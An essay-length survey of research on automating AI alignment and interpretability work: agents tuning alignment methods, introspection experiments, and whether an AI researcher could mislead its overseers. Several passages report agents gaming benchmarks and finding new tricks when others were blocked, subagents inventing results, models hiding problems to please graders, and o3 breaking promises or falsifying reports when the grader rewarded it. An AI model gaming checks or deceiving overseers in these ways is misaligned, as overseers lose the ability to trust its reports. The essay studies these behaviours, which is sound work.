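Here $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $A_{\text{true}}$ is the strong student's accuracy after training on the correct answers, and $A_{\text{method}}$ is the student's accuracy after learning only from the weak teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct answers. A method that gets the student to 65% recovers 5 of the 20 percentage points between them, so its PGR is 0.25.

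Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They could invent new methods, while the humans tuned existing ones. They could also submit answers as often as they liked and see their test score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test data. Humans also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction to start from. When Wen and colleagues left these directions out, the agents converged on a few approaches and did worse.

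The best method also worked on datasets of mathematics and computer code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, but also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models the agents used to find them.

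The agents also gamed the score. Some found ways to get the answers without solving the problem, and some used the scoring system to learn about the answers. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. This happened on a problem with an automatic grader, in an environment whose designers had worked hard to prevent gaming.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger and better-guarded experiment. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any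 results, and train a small model with it for about half an hour.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. No progress on the third would make the geometric mean zero.

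The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about a further benchmark. A separate program rejected methods that badly damaged the model's general abilities, and another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The last test used Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to draw out bad behaviour in conversation and an AI judge rates the conversation.

According to Anthropic's summary, the work closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they made the models safer in nearly all the Petri audits.

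For comparison, 28 safety researchers with relevant publications proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The margin depends heavily on which results are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure averages six proposals, while the agents' figure uses the best of many attempts in each run. Against the best human proposal, the agents did 20% better. The humans also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

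The score was still only a proxy for safety. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model processes), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse. Even with several benchmarks, the top-ranked methods may have been little safer than mid-ranked ones. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the Petri audit, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winning method 2.1. This is a warning sign and not yet an established finding, because Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, and small models may have little room for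 further improvement.

The check on general abilities was also weak. An earlier version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The models still passed the check because the samples were too small to confirm a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points.

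In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, though Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same audit used to measure the 65%.

Chen and colleagues list other limits. They did not test whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks, and frontier-lab researchers with more time and resources might have set a higher human baseline. Most importantly for delegation, the agents need a benchmark to work towards, and there is none for a failure that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to measure.

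This work used interpretability tools only to raise the score. Many of the sycophancy methods pushed the model's internal activity away from a "sycophantic direction" to produce cleaner training examples, and the jailbreak methods edited a direction associated with refusing requests. An agent could do this successfully without explaining why it worked, so a high score is not enough for research whose purpose is explanation.

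### Open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. They took the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published, so the answers couldn't be looked up, and gave each to an agent. They then asked researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, to review the results as they would conference submissions.

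One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate compute budget. The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

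The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little human help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' opening hypotheses were also sensible and resembled those the human researchers had started with.

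The agents then gave up on good ideas too quickly. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The tabular agent tried six approaches on small or artificial tests and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It concluded that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and wrote a paper saying so. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts to use the model's internals.

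This mistake matters a great deal for interpretability, because an AI researcher that looks for hidden aims inside a model will often report that it found none. That report is very weak evidence if the researcher tried six weak methods and stopped, and a reader who sees only a confident negative conclusion may not realise how limited the search was.

Each agent could send its draft to a reviewing agent that saw only the paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

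The agents showed no sign of misrepresenting their results to make the papers more attractive. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents' failures were honest failures of judgement, so they are good evidence about the kind of AI researcher discussed here.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. In a repeat of the tabular question using different software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in many of the same ways, although it used too much of its budget early, whereas the other agents had used too little. Later models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. A team considering delegating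 interpretability research can run a similar test by giving an agent a question that the team has recently answered but not yet published.

### What the client has to know

When an expert rejects a paper, the expert has spotted a problem that someone who knows less may miss. In his 2023 post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the main bottleneck in outsourcing intellectual work is the client's own ignorance. He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven mutually perpendicular red lines, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense, and the expert's skill can't make up for that.

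In Wentworth's main example, which involves interpretability, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects its internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive anyone. The boss wrongly concludes from this that the answer is trustworthy. Text can be free of deceptive intent and still have nothing to do with whether the action is a good idea.

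Clients in this position don't know they have failed, so they can't learn from the failure and try again. They also can't reliably pick out good experts, or train an AI to behave like one, because they can't tell expert work from a confident imitation. Wentworth thinks better interfaces could help a lot, but only if someone who understands the subject designs them or works closely with the designer. He recommends that clients learn more about alignment themselves. They don't need to become complete experts, because partial knowledge usually helps.

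A reviewer replied under Wentworth's essay that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were generally false, the reviewer points out, someone who had really solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The April experiment offers some support for this. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, although they already knew from the score which methods to look at.

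Even when checking research is easier than producing it, checking can still be too hard. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone split the evaluation into small tasks and AI systems debated the considerations for them. Checking a definition may be almost as hard as producing one. To check a definition of "goal", someone has to think of cases where it gives the wrong answer, which takes much the same insight as proposing a better definition. The reviewer also concedes that a reckless company could ask its own AI for advice and carry out the reckless plan it gets back.

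Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest for conceptual work. A manager who knows little about circuits can still see whether a model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", if someone competent designed the test. The manager has no similar way to check whether a theory of agency is sound.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies need to evaluate AI work in every field and will spend heavily on learning how. According to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, this may not be enough, because alignment research may not get a second chance and depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Capabilities research, by contrast, can recover from its failures and eventually faces objective measures such as revenue.

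### Adding up the evidence

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an overall judgement based on many findings. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this judgement could go badly wrong even if no AI is scheming. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus also has no precise standard, but people are good at it.

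Combining findings is less reliable when they share assumptions, as they often do. Suppose ten interpretability studies look for hidden aims in an unsafe model, and each has a 20% chance of missing them. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. But if all ten use the same sparse autoencoder, and there is a 10% chance that it captures none of the relevant features, the chance that all ten miss is at least 10%, roughly a million times higher. This can happen even if each study reports its own results correctly.

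Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of one model will tend to share blind spots, and training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI's mistakes may also differ from human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. And there will be far more research to read, so reviewers will feel pressure to hurry.

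Other sciences survive long periods of error because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, which eventually proved wrong. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe might discover the error only after releasing the model.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. One is to have an agent regularly condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, which would show how much they had captured. People could check a few studies much more carefully than hundreds. Another is to have one team plant errors in a body of research and see which ones a second team, with AI assistance, misses. For interpretability, a simpler precaution is to record which tools, datasets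 and models each finding depends on, and to count findings that share a dependency as one piece of evidence until someone repeats them by other means.

### Whether interpretability is easier to check

Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first and using the results to get better at judging the rest. For example, automated researchers could test different ways of helping people evaluate arguments. They could also do a great deal of interpretability research, which might show how far to trust an AI on questions where people can't check its answers. This plan works only if interpretability research is checkable.

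A proposal from 2025 gives a good reason to think that much of it is. A correct description of a model's internals should help someone predict what the model will do, and a program can score predictions. In the proposed set-up, an AI researcher invents a method for describing the inside of a model. A second AI uses the description to answer questions about the model that have definite answers but take a lot of computing to settle by trial and error, such as which of several training examples would improve the model most. It also tries to answer them without the description. In its simplest form, the method's reward on each task is

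$$R = (P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}) + c\,(F_{\text{without}} - F_{\text{with}})$$

where $P$ is how well the second AI does, $F$ is how much computation it uses, and $c$ sets the value of saving computation. The AI researcher never sees the tasks that decide its score, so it has to find a description that is useful in general.

This would let researchers grade a large part of interpretability by outcomes, without having to agree on what a good explanation looks like. It is only a design, but the Anthropic experiments suggest what its success would depend on. The August results are encouraging because methods that improved several benchmarks at once carried over to a hidden one. The prompt-injection result shows that a single kind of task would achieve little. The tasks would need to cover causes as well as patterns of activity, because agents are much worse at finding features that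 steer a model than features that fire on a concept. Given what happened in April, it would be unwise to assume the scoring was secure just because its designers couldn't think of a way to cheat it.

A high reward also wouldn't guarantee understanding. The winning method might be a set of separate predictors, each good at one kind of question, with no common account of how the model works. It could still help with monitoring a model, but it wouldn't contribute much to a theory.

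The proposal has narrower ambitions for alignment as a whole. It needs tasks whose answers a program can verify, and it rules out using an AI judge's opinion as the target, because the researcher would learn to exploit the judge's biases. That excludes many of the questions people most want to ask about dangerous behaviour. It also can't cover work that tries to turn a vague idea, such as power-seeking or willingness to accept correction, into a precise one, since nobody can write down the metric before doing the work. If a model's long-term plan unfolds over much more activity than any scored task covers, a description that does well on those tasks may leave the plan out. A developer could use the score to choose between two ways of describing a model's internals and still have to argue about whether either one shows what the model is trying to do.

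## Letting a model study itself

The LessWrong author feared an AI that understood its own cognition well enough to rewrite it. Current models can describe themselves to some extent, but researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the models' access to their own internals and how much from good guessing.

"Self-knowledge" covers several abilities, which the Dallas example helps to separate. A model predicts its own behaviour if it says in advance that it would answer "Austin". It reports an internal state if it says that the concept of Texas is active while it works. It explains its computation if it describes the path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" and says how replacing Texas with California would change the answer. To redesign itself, a system would need explanations of this kind for far more than one sentence.

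### Predicting its own answers

In 2025 Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow task) to answer hypothetical questions about itself, such as what the second character of its output would be for a given prompt. They then trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so it seems to have used information that the records left out.

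That something may be modest. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model could work out the answer it would give and read off the second character, without knowing anything about how it arrives at answers.

The comparison also has a flaw that Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, set out to fix. Every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself better for that reason alone. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

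$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Then they asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. They found that a model's stated preferences matched another model's probabilities more closely the more similar the two models were, but being the same model added nothing beyond that. The models judged grammar well by both methods, so they had understood the questions.

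Both results can be right, because Song and colleagues tested models that had no training in predicting themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than outsiders do, even without such training, although success on one task does not easily carry over to another.

### Reporting an internal state

Sampling temperature is a setting that makes a model's choice of words more predictable or more random. Earlier research had suggested that a model could detect whether its own temperature was high or low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judge their temperature. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were no better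 at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

This test is rather harsh, since temperature acts on the probabilities after the network has computed them, and the network has no internal copy of the setting. But the standard behind it is useful to anyone delegating research. Song and colleagues count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less, and there is little reason to ask the model if an outsider can do just as well.

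Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a better target, an internal state he had put there himself. To capture a concept such as "dust", he recorded the model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity on similar prompts about other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity, at a chosen layer and strength, while it answered a question.

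Researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject "thoughts", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept and stayed coherent. The model also had to report the injection before writing the injected word, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own text. In one trial that failed this requirement, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then changed its answer.

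Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with nothing injected, though that many trials can't exclude a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections also didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

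Noticing an injection is much easier than identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses didn't resemble the injected concept, though they should have if the model could tell what had changed inside it. Lederman and Mahowald think it names the right concept only because an injection makes a model more likely to say the injected word.

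Injection can also make a model agree to absurd claims. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect in Qwen. In the small Llama model that *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) examines, that tendency fully explains the yes-or-no answers. But the Llama model could still identify which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed, and did so far more often than chance, as long as they disturbed it in an early layer.

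*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) investigates how models produce these reports. In Google's Gemma3-27B, some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. The detection circuit was missing before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Models may therefore be able to detect more than they normally report.

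The circuit is real, but it might respond to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which they left the model's internals alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled these trials as injections. Even when the options were an injection, a manipulated prompt and nothing unusual, the models did not reliably distinguish the first two.

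Singh and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so their result may not apply to Claude. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a concept he had injected into the model's activations as it processed those words, which suggests they don't simply mistake an injection for text. But he didn't ask them to distinguish an injected obsession from one described in the prompt.

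### Explaining its own computation

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026) is the work closest to what an AI doing interpretability research would do. Li, Guo and colleagues used ordinary interpretability methods to collect facts about a target model, then fine-tuned several models to state those facts. One of these explainers was always a copy of the target, but the target itself stayed fixed, so this is "self-explanation" only in a loose sense.

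The explainers learned three tasks. In the first, they received a feature direction and described what activates it. Li and colleagues graded these descriptions against existing labels and with a correlation score like OpenAI's, so neither grade measures the feature's effects.

The second task was to predict the result of a causal test. Li and colleagues ran the target on a prompt $x$, such as "Paris is the capital of", but replaced some of its activity with activity from another prompt $x'$, such as "Rome is the capital of". The target's output was then

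$$M\big(x;\; h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ the position in the text. The explainer had to say whether the answer would change and, if so, to what.

In the third task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. Before the training, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half of them.

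The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer got the whole result right, with Qwen3-8B as the target.

| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The trained copy of Qwen clearly did best. These two explainers are about the same size, but a much larger model didn't do better than a copy either. When the task was to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 against the existing labels. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 63.9 with a randomly initialised converter between the two models' activity.

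The copy also needed far less training data, which reduces the cost of labelling. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, it reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen3-8B reached between 24% and 66% of its own final scores, which were lower than the copy's.

### Introspection or a shared format

Li and colleagues see these results as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues offer a simpler reading. A model and its copy store information in the same format, so a direction that means "city" in one means "city" in the other, while an unrelated model first has to learn to translate between formats. On this reading, the copy's advantage comes from the shared format and doesn't show that the copy has any special ability to examine itself.

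Li and colleagues' data fit this reading well. On the feature task, first training the converter to line up the two models' activity raised the 70B model's score from 63.9 to 74.1. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model closely related to the target, scored 77.0, which is as good as the target's own copy. Li and colleagues also found that explainers do better the more their activity resembles the target's.

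Explaining something recorded from a model is also different from noticing it as it happens. In the feature task, Li and colleagues extracted a direction from the target and gave it to the explainer as an input. An explainer could become very good at this task and still be unable to say anything about what was happening inside it at that moment.

To separate the two readings, an experiment needs a control and an intervention. The control is a twin model that uses the same internal format and sees the same text, but has no access to the target's current run. The intervention changes a value inside the target during that run without changing the text. If the target's report follows the new value and the twin's doesn't, a shared format can't explain the result. The target must also report unaltered values, since otherwise it might only be detecting that something is odd.

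Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, carried out the intervention half of this on single values, such as the activity of one neuron at one word. They trained small models to report the value, then replaced it during a run. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports matched the natural values well but often failed to match the replaced ones, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the value from other clues, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Checking the reports only against natural values would not have revealed this.

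Their remedy was to include replaced values in the training, with the loss (the quantity that training makes small)

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first two terms, balanced by $w$, penalise wrong reports of natural and replaced values, and the last penalises changes to the model's ordinary output. After this training, the reports followed the replaced values much better and stayed accurate on natural ones. They also generalised better to unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. So a model can learn to make reports that causally depend on the value being reported, but standard training on correct answers doesn't ensure this.

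A preference or an aim is harder to replace than a single number. For those cases, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested whether a decision and the report about it use the same parts of the network. They trained models to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as someone who cares a lot about how noisy a washing machine is. The models saw only example choices, never the preferences. In a separate conversation, the models stated how much weight they gave each attribute.

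One 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Partway through training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. These figures later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. Some smaller models chose well, but their descriptions tended to contradict their choices.

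Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For each component they had added in training, they scored how much it contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. An auditor could use such a measure without understanding the report. But the measure comes from a narrow setting with simple preferences, and nobody has shown that it would work on a model's broader aims.

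Singh and colleagues would not count even a fully grounded report as introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule that flags an alteration whenever some activity gets unusually large could be reliable without representing the model's own state as such. This distinction matters for theories of mind but much less for delegation, because an auditor can use a reliable rule without settling whether the model is aware of anything.

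### Errors in self-reports

Most self-reports come from models without this special training. Barez and colleagues describe several ways such reports go wrong other than deliberate misreporting, which is part of the question of the AI's honesty.

Confabulation means giving a plausible but unfounded explanation, which models learn to do from human writing. For example, a model may give a memorised answer and then present a chain of reasoning that it never used. Training that rewards helpful answers can encourage this, because a convincing explanation looks more helpful than an admission of ignorance. Confabulation can be mixed with accurate reporting. In Lindsey's successful trials, Claude often added vivid details about how the injected thought felt, but he could verify only that it had noticed the injection and named the concept.

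Miscalibration means a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. A model may be well calibrated on simple factual questions but poorly calibrated about its reasoning. Models can even give a false answer with high confidence when they have learned the right one.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy, sometimes greatly. With one prompt in *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was 75.2% accurate at judging whether an injection had taken place. Adding a document that encouraged the model to believe it could introspect lowered accuracy to 37.9%, because the model then reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none. An auditor who tries to help a model by telling it that it can introspect may just get more false reports.

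Barez and colleagues propose four checks on a self-report:

1. Run a causal test on whatever the model says it used, by suppressing the feature or replacing the fact that it names.
2. Compare it with other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, classifiers that read internal activity, and circuit tracing.
3. Rephrase the question and ask again. The explanation should stay the same, and it should also be similar for inputs that other methods show the model handles in the same way.
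4. Compare the model's confidence with its record. If it claims to be 80% sure of a set of explanations, about 80% of them should match what the other methods find.

The causal test deserves the most weight. Consistency is weak evidence, since a model that answered "apple" to every version of a question would be perfectly consistent. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if they all rely on the same clues in the text.

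Because of those clues, researchers also need to compare the model with an outsider that sees only the text. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had apparently learned to report labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models or better. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) likewise shows that, for some tasks, descriptions of a model's activity contain nothing that the describing model couldn't get from the input.

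*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this comparison to tools that read a model's activity. An AI predictor reads a conversation and estimates how the target model would have behaved if some detail had been different. It can also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the target's activity. Barez and colleagues report that the predictor did no better with these tools than with the conversation alone. The tools only read activity, so tools that change it might have helped.

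### An instrument without a theory

A copy of the target model, or a close relative, is convenient for labeling millions of features, as long as the team checks its answers with causal tests.

The copy could do all of this without a theory of itself. Li and colleagues used existing interpretability methods to produce the facts that the explainers learned to state, so the copy learned to answer kinds of question that people could already answer with those methods. Tang and colleagues' models could report a neuron from new positions in a text, but not neurons or layers that were missing from their training. A model with a general understanding of its own workings should have been able to report at least some of those. Predicting that one change would turn "France" into "Italy" also requires much less than knowing how the model stores and retrieves facts in general.

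This makes the LessWrong scenario look further off, but it doesn't remove the worry. An AI doing research with access to its own weights could study a copy of itself with the same causal tests that people use, so it wouldn't need introspection. It could slowly build a theory that it could never have reported when asked.

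## Whether the AI researcher could mislead its overseers

Everything so far has assumed that the AI researcher is honest. A developer can't take that for granted.

### The circularity objection

The worry can be put as a short argument:

1. People want interpretability because they can't verify a model's aims from its behaviour. A model with the intended aims and a model that only acts as if it had them can pass all the same tests.
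2. An AI researcher is also a model, and its reports are part of its behaviour. So people can't verify its aims from its reports.
3. Therefore its reports can't by themselves certify that it, or a copy of it, has the intended aims.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* calls handing alignment research to AI a chicken-and-egg problem, because AI can safely take over the research only if people have already done a good deal of alignment work. The alignment researchers interviewed for the article knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently.

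The argument is valid, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let $R$ be the report "my copy has no hidden aims". Then

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid R)}{P(\text{scheming}\mid R)} = \frac{P(R\mid \text{honest})}{P(R\mid \text{scheming})}\times\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{scheming})}$$

An honest AI with an honest copy would write $R$, and so would a scheming AI that wanted to protect a scheming copy. The first fraction on the right is therefore about 1, and the report barely changes the odds. A report that the copy does have hidden aims is more useful because it gives people something specific to test.

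But the conclusion depends on the words "by themselves". An AI's interpretability work can be useful before anybody has proved the AI trustworthy. If a report comes with an experiment that people can rerun, the evidence is the experiment's result, and the aims of whoever proposed it matter much less. For example, replacing the Texas features with California features would have produced "Sacramento" even if a scheming AI had suggested the swap.

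Step 1 is also too strong if it means that behaviour can never reveal aims. Two models that behave alike in ordinary tests may behave differently in an experiment designed to tell them apart.

Science works even though nobody can read a human colleague's aims. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a human researcher is trying to do good work, but that this evidence may be harder to get for an AI. Scientific review has also rarely had to withstand much deliberate sabotage. Transformer gives the example of a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud. The theory it supported guided the field for nearly 20 years, possibly in the wrong direction.

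How a developer should respond to this risk depends on why a report might be wrong. Training may have rewarded the AI for reports that please its overseers, the AI may share an error with the model it is studying, or the AI may be scheming.

### Reports that please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both lead to the same behavior, so nobody can see which one the model has learned.

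In research, the difference matters whenever a reviewer would prefer a wrong answer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so would lower their score. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that it had not flagged but could identify immediately when asked. Asking an AI researcher directly what is wrong with its report is therefore an easy precaution.

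Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They change that belief and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of AI-written documents, such as fake memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Then both copies wrote code, and Højmark and colleagues compared how often each used a given style $f$:

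$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is the rate of $f$ in the copy where the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The second is the rate of $f$ in the copy where these preferences are reversed. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference over $D$'s.

The documents include the second party because a model that had learned only about the grader's taste might conclude that users want the same thing, and change its code to please them. The documents also avoid describing how AI models behave, since a model could imitate the description. Højmark and colleagues chose training over a prompt partly because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

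To validate the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome this.

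They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The versions differed little when neither party was the grader, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to any documents they were trained on.

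The most striking experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one wanted the task finished and the other wanted honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

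| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it saw any documents, so it did not learn to lie from them. It mostly stopped lying when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended on the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. An AI researcher with this disposition might report its findings honestly only while it thought the grader rewarded honesty.

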